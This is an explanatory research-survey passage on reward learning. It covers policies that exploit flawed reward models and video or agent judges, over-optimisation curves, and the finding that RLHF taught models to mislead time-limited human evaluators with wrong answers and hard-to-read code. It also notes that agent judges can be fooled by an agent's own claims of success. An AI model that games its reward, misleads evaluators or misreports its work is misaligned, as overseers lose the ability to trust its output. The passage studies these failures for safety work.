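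The judges failed in different ways. With GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, policies usually found behaviour that the judge rated highly but didn't do the task. SOLE-R1 more often detected the failure but gave scores too flat or noisy to learn from, which is the same problem that sparse progress causes. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 without realistic failed attempts in its training data, policies exploited it much more.

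A rising success rate can hide this kind of exploitation. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. At first it succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in another 14%. The next table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |
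| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The 1.6-point rise in wrong-drawer failures is within the margin of error, but the other two rises are not. When Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, the policy trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training and 10% after training on the true reward.

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for the initial policy's successes, 0.61 for its wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training makes behaviour more common when it scores above the alternatives, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common, and failures that achieved nothing became less common. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges mostly catch wrong-object failures, but they mainly studied a general model, so scoring these failures too highly may be more typical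 of specialised judges.

Luo and colleagues removed the effect by changing what Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images. Success then rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The method needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also avoided the extra wrong-drawer failures on the real arm.

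The layout of a scene can determine whether training amplifies a judge's error. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one beside it. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in one position, whichever cube that was. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts when the wrong cube was in that position, and reduced them to zero when the cubes were swapped. Luo and colleagues had predicted both results from the initial policy's scores alone.

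## When does an accurate reward model still produce bad behaviour?

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on labelled pairs held back from its training. Those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so the test covers only familiar behaviour. If the reward model overrates behaviour that no labelled pair contains, policy training tends to find it, because it searches for whatever scores highest. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy on a standard benchmark can be similarly misleading for language models, because the reward model scores only the policy's own replies during training.

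### High test accuracy and failed tasks

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the main experiment on this gap, which used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

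For each task, they took an expert policy and made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, which gave 324 attempts of varying quality. They compared every attempt with every other, for a total of 52,326 pairs, all with error-free synthetic labels. They then fitted a reward model to these pairs and trained a policy on it for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
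|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one (45 against 3 on Reacher, for example). The policies maximised the reward they received, so the learning algorithm wasn't at fault.

A shortage of labels explains only part of the result. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% on Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% on Reacher and from 0% to 1% on Itch Scratching. By contrast, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the expert policy scored about as high as the trained one, or higher, under the rewards learned from the two larger datasets. Tien and colleagues think this is because HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly as an input.

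### How the spoon ended up behind the head

The feeding task shows most clearly how a reward model that fits nearly all the data can still get the goal wrong. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth. The reward model learned to use the signed distance instead, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The table simplifies this to one dimension and counts positions in front of the mouth as positive.

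| Spoon position | Reward from true distance | Reward from signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | +10 |
| 30 cm behind | −30 | +30 |

The two rules agree whenever the spoon stays in front of the face, and most attempts in the data approached from the front. Suppose 2% of attempts end with the spoon behind the head. About 4% of random pairs include such an attempt, so the signed rule still scores about 96% on the test even if it gets all of those pairs wrong. But a robot that maximises the signed rule pushes the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head.

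This problem arose because the attempts in the data approached the mouth from only one side. Removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model did not help, because distance to the mouth is relevant to feeding. Including attempts from both sides would have helped.

### Irrelevant inputs

On Reacher, the policy performed badly mostly because of inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles and how fast the joints turn. Tien and colleagues call these inputs distractors. Removing all of them greatly improved the policy, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it did.

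In the training data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. Suppose it gives 1 point for each centimetre closer to the target and 0.01 for each unit of speed. If attempts in the data differ by about 10 units of speed, this adds 0.1 points and rarely changes which attempt scores higher. But an arm that spins 5,000 units faster gains 50 points. The trained Reacher policy did something like this, folding its arm and spinning very fast.

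When a reward model gives a feature a mistaken weight, the resulting error on a held-out test is that weight multiplied by the feature's range in ordinary behaviour. Optimisation can make this error larger because the agent may be able to move the feature well outside that range. A task is riskier if it has many irrelevant inputs and the agent can push some of them far beyond their usual values.

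### Noise, network size and missing information

Noisy labels made the problem worse without lowering test accuracy much. One simulated labeller, which chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, but its labels led to far worse policies than error-free labels did. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

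Larger reward networks didn't reliably help either. Only Feeding, with the largest dataset, improved steadily as the network grew. Tien and colleagues also compared learned rewards directly with the true reward using EPIC, a distance that is zero for equivalent rewards and depends on the behaviour used for the comparison.

| Reward model | Distance from true reward on the labelled behaviour | Distance on behaviour during policy training |
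|---|---|---|
| Error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both comparisons, the reward that looked better on the labelled behaviour was worse on the behaviour that policy training produced. Although there are only two comparisons, they show that the reward model with the best test result can be the wrong one to choose.

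Missing information did even more harm. When the Feeding reward model had no data on where the food was, the robot carried the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success was 4%. With full information, success was 97% in this comparison and 60% in the main experiment, so results differ a lot between set-ups, but hardly enough to explain the drop to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without data on the food's location, so only the reward model needed this information.

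Itch Scratching is difficult for a different reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs contained enough information to determine this, but more data, larger networks and removing distractors all failed to produce a good policy. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that networks rely on a few features that correlate with reward throughout an attempt, rather than on a combination that matters only at certain moments.

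### Features that move with success

In the Reacher data, speed was only loosely connected with success. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested a cue that always matched the correct choice in training. A simulated arm had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the test swapped the colours. The table shows the accuracy of a standard reward model trained on one task at a time.

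| Task | Numerical inputs, usual colours | Numerical inputs, swapped | Image inputs, usual colours | Image inputs, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

An accuracy below 50% means the model usually preferred the wrong cube. The effect was much larger with image inputs, where colour is easier to detect than size. But the Push model with numerical inputs was almost unaffected, so a perfect correlation in the data doesn't always make the model learn the wrong feature.

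Training on more varied tasks helped. The larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two, so a model trained on all four had evidence against using colour alone. With images, its accuracy on swapped colours rose from 17% to 53% on Pick and from 5% to 59% on Pull. Adding a stated reason to each label ("the cube is larger") raised accuracy to 96% and 98%. However, the reasons were synthetic and always named the right feature, which people may not do.

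Correlations like these can arise from competent behaviour alone. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds with misleading features. In some, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, the water is calm only at the goal, so the labels fit "keep the water calm" as well as "reach the goal". An agent that sometimes stops elsewhere provides the evidence needed to distinguish the two explanations.

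In one of these worlds, which contains lava, standard reward learning earned an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some of the five runs learned the wrong goal. A method that chose informative attempts and ranked them all in one list raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. Two simpler ways of choosing informative pairs were often no better than the standard method. Every method did poorly on a task where the agent had to find the right door.

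### Rewards with loose timing

Comparisons fix the sum of rewards over a clip but not the step at which each reward falls. Suppose a game awards a point for opening a door, but the reward model gives the credit one step too early, when the player is standing in front of the door. If clips are 25 steps long, 26 clip positions include at least one of those two steps. 24 of them include both, so the misplaced credit leaves the sum unchanged in more than 90% of these clips.

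The policy depends heavily on whether the agent can stand in front of the door, step away and come back without opening it. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. The inference suggests that the risk is greatest when an agent can repeatedly reach the point just before success without ever succeeding.

### Why a small average error guarantees little

A reward model's average error depends on how often each behaviour occurs in the labelled data, and optimisation changes how often the language model produces each behaviour. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a language model writes good outputs, truly worth 0, and a few bad ones, truly worth −1. The reward model overrates the bad ones.

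Suppose 0.1% of outputs are bad and the reward model scores them at +1. It misorders only pairs with one good and one bad output, which are 0.2% of random pairs. Training with the usual penalty on drift multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

| Strength of optimisation ($\beta$) | Share of bad outputs after training |
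|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

The reward model is the same in every row and agrees with the true reward on 99.8% of the original pairs. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\beta}{2} \times C \times V$$

Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one, measured by true reward minus the drift penalty. $V$ is the variance of the reward model's error on the labelled outputs. $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy between the trained one and the best one makes an output more common than it is in the labelled data.

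With $\beta = 10$, bad outputs become 957 times as common, so $C$ is 957. Although $V$ is only 0.004, the bound on regret is about 19. The actual regret is about 1.6. A small error therefore guarantees little when $C$ is large. If the labelled data could never contain an output that the policy might produce, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. The result also assumes a finite set of outputs and training that reaches the exact optimum of the penalised reward.

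*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar bound, in which the policy's distance from the reward model's training data amplifies the model's error.

These results suggest penalising a policy for leaving familiar behaviour. Tien and colleagues tried this by training a classifier to distinguish labelled behaviour from new behaviour and subtracting from the reward a penalty based on the classifier's output. The agent exploited the classifier too and performed even worse. The drift penalty for language models avoids this weakness because developers calculate it from the model's probabilities instead of training a classifier to estimate it.

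### Frozen rewards and fresh agents

The early Pong agents that prolonged rallies without scoring had learned from comparisons collected only at the start of training. Ibarz and colleagues tested a more favourable case by freezing the reward model from the most successful run on each Atari game and using it to train a new agent from scratch.

Training new agents on a finished reward model did not significantly improve results in any game, although a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained alongside a changing reward model. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model. These are the three games that the researchers had chosen for being hard to explore. One plausible reason is that the demonstrations showed a narrow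 route through a large game, leaving most of its states without labels.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested learned rewards mainly by retraining. They trained one agent together with a reward model, then froze the reward model and trained fresh agents on it. On HalfCheetah, they varied the first agent's training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the first agent's performance but worsened that of the fresh agents.

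McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-practised agent fills the comparisons with good running. The reward model learns to distinguish good running from very good running, but learns little about the clumsy movements a fresh agent starts with. This fits Tien and colleagues' better results on HalfCheetah, where the attempts in their data ranged from expert to entirely random. The two studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that the spread of the data matters as well as the task.

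In a second experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. It rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model's scores there were largely arbitrary, and a fresh agent could find a high score there and stay. With a single reward network, some fresh agents did much better than the original agent, and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. Averaging five networks reduced the falsely high scores, and every fresh agent then did at least as well as the original. Averaging hardly changed the original agent's performance, so testing only that agent would not have revealed the problem.

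Retraining is therefore a stricter test than label accuracy or the first agent's score. It matters most if developers plan to reuse the reward model, for example to train a larger policy. If they need only one policy for one unchanging environment, they can keep the first agent and discard the reward model.

### Does continued labelling repair the errors?

Continuing to update the reward model during training can stop an agent from exploiting its errors. When the agent finds a loophole, people see clips of the new behaviour and mark it as bad, so its predicted reward falls. Ibarz and colleagues found that this worked in Atari games. Game scores sometimes dropped temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but reward hacking persisted only when labelling had stopped.

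New labels also need to cover the outputs that an optimised model might favour. In the example with 0.1% bad outputs, suppose there are 100 kinds of bad output and each label corrects only the output it describes. Of 70,000 labels on the original model's outputs, about 70 fall on bad ones, covering about half of the 100 kinds. With $\beta = 10$, the trained model still writes bad outputs more than 90% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead label outputs that an optimised model might favour, with extra weight on rare ones. About 1,540 labels are enough to correct every kind with 95% probability. A real reward model generalises between similar outputs, so the difference between the two methods should usually be smaller. Their method also assumes a limit on how wrong the reward model is, which developers usually can't check.

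Collecting new labels during training doesn't guarantee a repair either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old attempts, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary, and the large number of old pairs may have diluted the effect of the new ones.

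In language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation tends to decrease over successive rounds of feedback, with diminishing gains. Restarting each round from the original model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies initialised in other ways often failed to recover from early mistakes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gets some of the benefit without new labels by refitting the reward model with more weight on old examples that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved summaries and chat replies, but reweighting can't add information about behaviour that no old example contains.

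Labels can't teach a reward model which of two features matters if the features always occur together in training. If every large cube in the training environment is red, no policy can produce a clip with a large blue one, however many clips people label. Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons in the cube-picking task from 200 to 2,000, but standard methods improved only slightly on tests with swapped colours. Confusing colour with size does no harm until someone changes the cubes, and labelling may have ended by then.

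Some tasks make continued labelling too expensive or dangerous. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses simulations of insulin treatment, motorway traffic and pandemic lockdowns, plus a toy tomato-watering task. An attempt at the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps, and the researchers used synthetic labels because enough expert judgements would have cost too much. Labelling can also be dangerous without a simulator, because a harmful attempt has to happen before anyone can label it. A simulator lets people compare a harmful treatment with a safe one before any patient receives either.

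The paper's method, PBRR, makes better use of each label. It starts with a flawed hand-written reward, such as one for average traffic speed that leads automated cars to block a motorway entrance. It then learns a correction to that reward by comparing attempts by the current policy with those by a reference policy. PBRR is designed to leave the reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly, and to favour lowering the worse attempt's score where the ranking is wrong.

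PBRR matched or beat the other methods on all four tasks within the available number of labels. Several of the others also reached good policies eventually, but their performance fluctuated or got worse as more labels arrived. This is a serious problem in practice because nobody can tell when to stop without the true reward.

The repaired rewards also worked reliably for training new policies from different random starts. Longer training on these rewards maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually made treatment worse in the insulin simulation.

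## Which language tasks can human judgement train?

Summarising was one of the first language tasks that researchers trained with human comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a team at OpenAI started with a model that had learned from examples to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the team trained the reward model and policy in the usual way. People preferred the resulting summaries to the ones the posters had written. OpenAI then used the same method for InstructGPT, which follows written instructions.

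Tasks with short replies avoid most of the difficulties of games and robotics. A labeller reads everything the policy produced, so none of its behaviour goes unseen. Two summaries of the same post usually differ in some way that matters, so labellers can pick the better one in most comparisons. The policy already writes fluently, which makes good replies easy to find. The difficulty that carries over most directly is that irrelevant features can correlate with success. For example, a longer summary tends to cover more of the post, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself.

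### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the learned reward after the true reward has started to fall. Measuring it takes far more labels than people can cheaply provide. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models.

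They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far each method moved the policy, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as its replies become less typical of the starting model. For best-of-n it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward follows

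$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where the starting policy scores 0. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. The next table uses invented coefficients, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, to show the shape of the best-of-n curve.

| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
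|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and declines more gradually, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies and then tested it with 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to results that were already known.

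More comparisons raised the peak true reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many helped a lot. Larger reward models also did better. A larger policy gained less from the training but didn't over-optimise more. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy worked like stopping early, because at any given distance from that policy the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

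If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores would partly select for positive noise. The true reward would then rise more slowly than the learned one, but it would never fall. Since the true reward does fall, either the errors are not normally distributed or they depend on something the policy can exploit, such as length.

Later work has mostly extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for length in these methods changed the results but did not remove over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels, which Gao and colleagues did not have. When a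 70-billion-parameter model replaced the labellers, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, for both best-of-n and another optimisation method.

Larger reward models can help prevent policies from earning higher scores just by writing longer replies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score largely this way, while reply lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. However, a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that evaluators with better reasoning are not necessarily more robust to over-optimisation.

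In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the labeller is right by definition, so the curve shows errors in learning from the labels but not errors in the labels themselves. Errors in the labels matter more when answers are hard to check.

### Answers that people can't check in time

Among text tasks, judging a long argument about a long document is most like judging the robot gripper that only seemed to hold an object. The reader can see the whole argument, but the evidence that would show whether it is right is elsewhere and takes time to find.

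In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training affects people's judgement in such cases. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, using their own test cases if they wished. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct decisions.

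Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions, one trained on general chat preferences and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too little human data to train one for the programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise.

Training hardly changed how often the models were right. The table shows how the evaluators' judgements changed. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

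| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the arguments were leading people to the wrong answer. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort. Those programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's wrong program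 passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for actual correctness, its accuracy improved and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The cause therefore seems to be the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

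### Was the training set-up realistic?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later tried to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. When they reran the original training, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

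They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, and switched to a newer language model that could process it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying flat. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the learned reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the cuts alone don't explain the original pattern.

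The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with little time can't check a long document either. They add that many developers have to cut long inputs.

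Chandna and colleagues are right that the results on questions are little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The original paper presented its set-up as standard practice, but a developer would normally fix a policy that had no access to the text it was answering questions about. The human measurements are still valid, though, and the set-up is a fairly good model of a task where nobody checks the evidence. It also combines two problems, since the reward model couldn't recognise a right answer and the policy usually had no way to find one.

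The programming result is less vulnerable, because its reward came from running the code. Cuts still affected about a third of the programming problems, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws accounted for most of the effect, but nobody has rerun that experiment.

### Accuracy by kind of answer

Reward models judge some kinds of answer much better than others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests each model on prompts with four replies, only one of which is acceptable, so guessing scores 25%. The table summarises the scores the paper lists for 21 leading models.

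| Kind of prompt | What makes a reply wrong | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | It answers a slightly different request | 94% | 98% |
| Safety | It complies when it should refuse, or the reverse | 92% | 97% |
| Factual accuracy | It contains a false statement | 76% | 87% |
| Mathematics | The answer is incorrect | 71% | 90% |
| Precise instructions | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 45% | 66% |

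This order doesn't match how hard the replies are to check. A short program or a patient person can check a reply for the letter "u" without error, yet reward models do worst on this kind of task. Performance on mathematics depends largely on the base model. Small reward models built on Qwen 2.5, which is good at mathematics, beat ones ten times their size built on Llama. For safety and factual accuracy, the choice of preference data mattered more.

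The order isn't stable either. In *RM-OPD* (2026), one newer reward model averaged 86% on mathematics, 79% on safety and 74% on code across twelve sets of test pairs. On the *RewardBench 2* prompts, it scored 79% on mathematics and 70% on safety. Its code results ranged from 61% on one benchmark to 95% on another, a much wider gap than between the three averages. Even if reward models are generally good at code, a developer can't infer that one will be good at judging a particular set of programs.

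Malik and colleagues also tested questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should treat "red" and "green" as a tie, scoring them about equally and both well above a wrong answer. The best model scored 91% on a measure that combines these two requirements.

### Does accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

A reward model's accuracy predicts how well it performs in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies on seven standard tests, and the models' average accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the resulting scores. Accuracy on factual prompts was the best single predictor, and accuracy on mathematics predicted results in both mathematics and programming. Scores for staying on topic and for handling ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures those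 skills directly.

The link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance is much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one policy with 17 different reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's average from 54.1 to about 60, so beyond a modest level, extra accuracy helped little. Some of the most accurate reward models did worse because they were built on a different model from the policy or trained on different kinds of prompt. They therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the reward model itself.

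The difference between the two methods makes sense because best-of-16 only chooses among replies that the starting model wrote, while reinforcement learning changes what the model writes. Accuracy on a fixed set of replies is therefore a fair test for best-of-16, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much the reward varies among the model's replies.

Other benchmarks show the same weakness. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the top models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between its own ranking of reward models and the ranking of the policies trained with them. The other two benchmarks it compared reached 0.14 at most.

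Fewer results are broken down by domain for reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with the 72-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 3% but changed programming scores by less than 1%. For factual accuracy, following precise instructions and safety, the best evidence that a reward model's accuracy carries over still comes from best-of-n sampling.

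### One verdict for a hundred steps

Language models now also work as agents that operate a browser, phone or computer, and a single task may take a hundred steps. If the only feedback is whether the task succeeded, that feedback is as sparse as in Montezuma's Revenge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks with about nine subgoals each, points out that an agent scores zero whether it fails at the first subgoal or the ninth.

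Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task with nine subgoals, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, they all get the same score, so the agent learns nothing from them.

| Success rate at each subgoal | Whole task succeeds | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 98% |
| 80% | 13% | 68% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

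Counting subgoals would solve this problem, since even at 50% the attempts would reach different subgoals in more than 99% of groups. The agent here has an advantage over one learning Atari, because it starts from a pretrained language model that may already manage most subgoals.

Judging a run is also harder, because someone has to read a long record of screenshots and actions. People do this fairly well but not perfectly. In Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues' *AgentRewardBench* (2025), two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs that both judged. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators agreed 88.4% of the time.

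Model judges have improved quickly but still accept too many failures. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,302 web runs, and only 69.8% of the runs accepted by the most precise judge were real successes. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer models on 1,019 runs across the web, phones and two desktop systems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of the runs correctly, but only 69.7% of 284 hard cases, which were mostly runs on which the human annotators had disagreed. About 70% of those hard cases were failures, so a judge that rejected every run would have done equally well on them.

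As with video judges, a judge with about 90% accuracy can still accept more failures than successes if the agent rarely succeeds. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 91% of successes and 89% of failures, so at a success rate of 5%, about 70% of the runs it accepts would be failures.

In two-thirds of the wrong verdicts that Sun and colleagues examined, a judge had accepted an unfinished task as complete. The judges relied heavily on what the agent had written about its own work. Changing which screenshots they saw moved average accuracy by less than half a point, but removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. This weakness is specific to language agents, because robots in videos don't describe what they are doing. It allows reward hacking, since an agent can earn a reward by saying that it has succeeded.

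Using several judges barely helps, because judges tend to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the three best judges beat the best single judge by about a point. Rerunning one judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. Sun and colleagues tested models current in mid-2026, so newer ones may do better, but the shared bias towards success appeared in every model family they tried.

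### Judging steps instead of outcomes

Judging each step would give an agent more feedback, but steps are harder to judge than outcomes. For *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to label all 5,634 steps in 278 computer tasks chosen because their outcomes were hard to determine. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Judge | Did the run succeed? | Which steps were mistakes? |
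|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 82 | – |
| GPT-5.5, working as an agent | 78 | – |
| SeekJudge with two large models | 75 | 46 |
| SeekJudge with one small model | 74 | 38 |

Only about 9% of steps were mistakes, which explains part of the gap between the last two columns. Still, a judge gives a noisy signal if it finds a third to two-fifths of the bad steps and is wrong about at least half of the steps it flags.

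Step scores can nevertheless help when they only supplement a verdict on the whole run. SeekJudge's reward for a run of $N$ steps is

$$R = S_{\text{run}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k$$

where $S_{\text{run}}$ scores the outcome and $S_k$ scores step $k$. Because the formula averages the step scores, an agent can't collect more reward just by adding steps, which removes the kind of profitable loop that traps game agents. Wan and colleagues trained one agent to edit presentations using different versions of the reward. On new tasks it succeeded 35.9% of the time with a yes-or-no verdict, 33.6% with a graded verdict, and 38.8% with a graded verdict plus step scores. Repeated runs typically differed by about 2 points, so the gain from step scores over the graded verdict is probably real, but the gain over the yes-or-no verdict is less certain.

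Judging individual steps also reintroduces the problem of misleading intermediate states. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the basket because the site requires a login. The agent gets full marks for process because it did everything well, but none for outcome. The paper keeps the two scores separate for this reason. If a developer merged them and gave too much weight to process, an agent could score well by nearly finishing every task without completing any.

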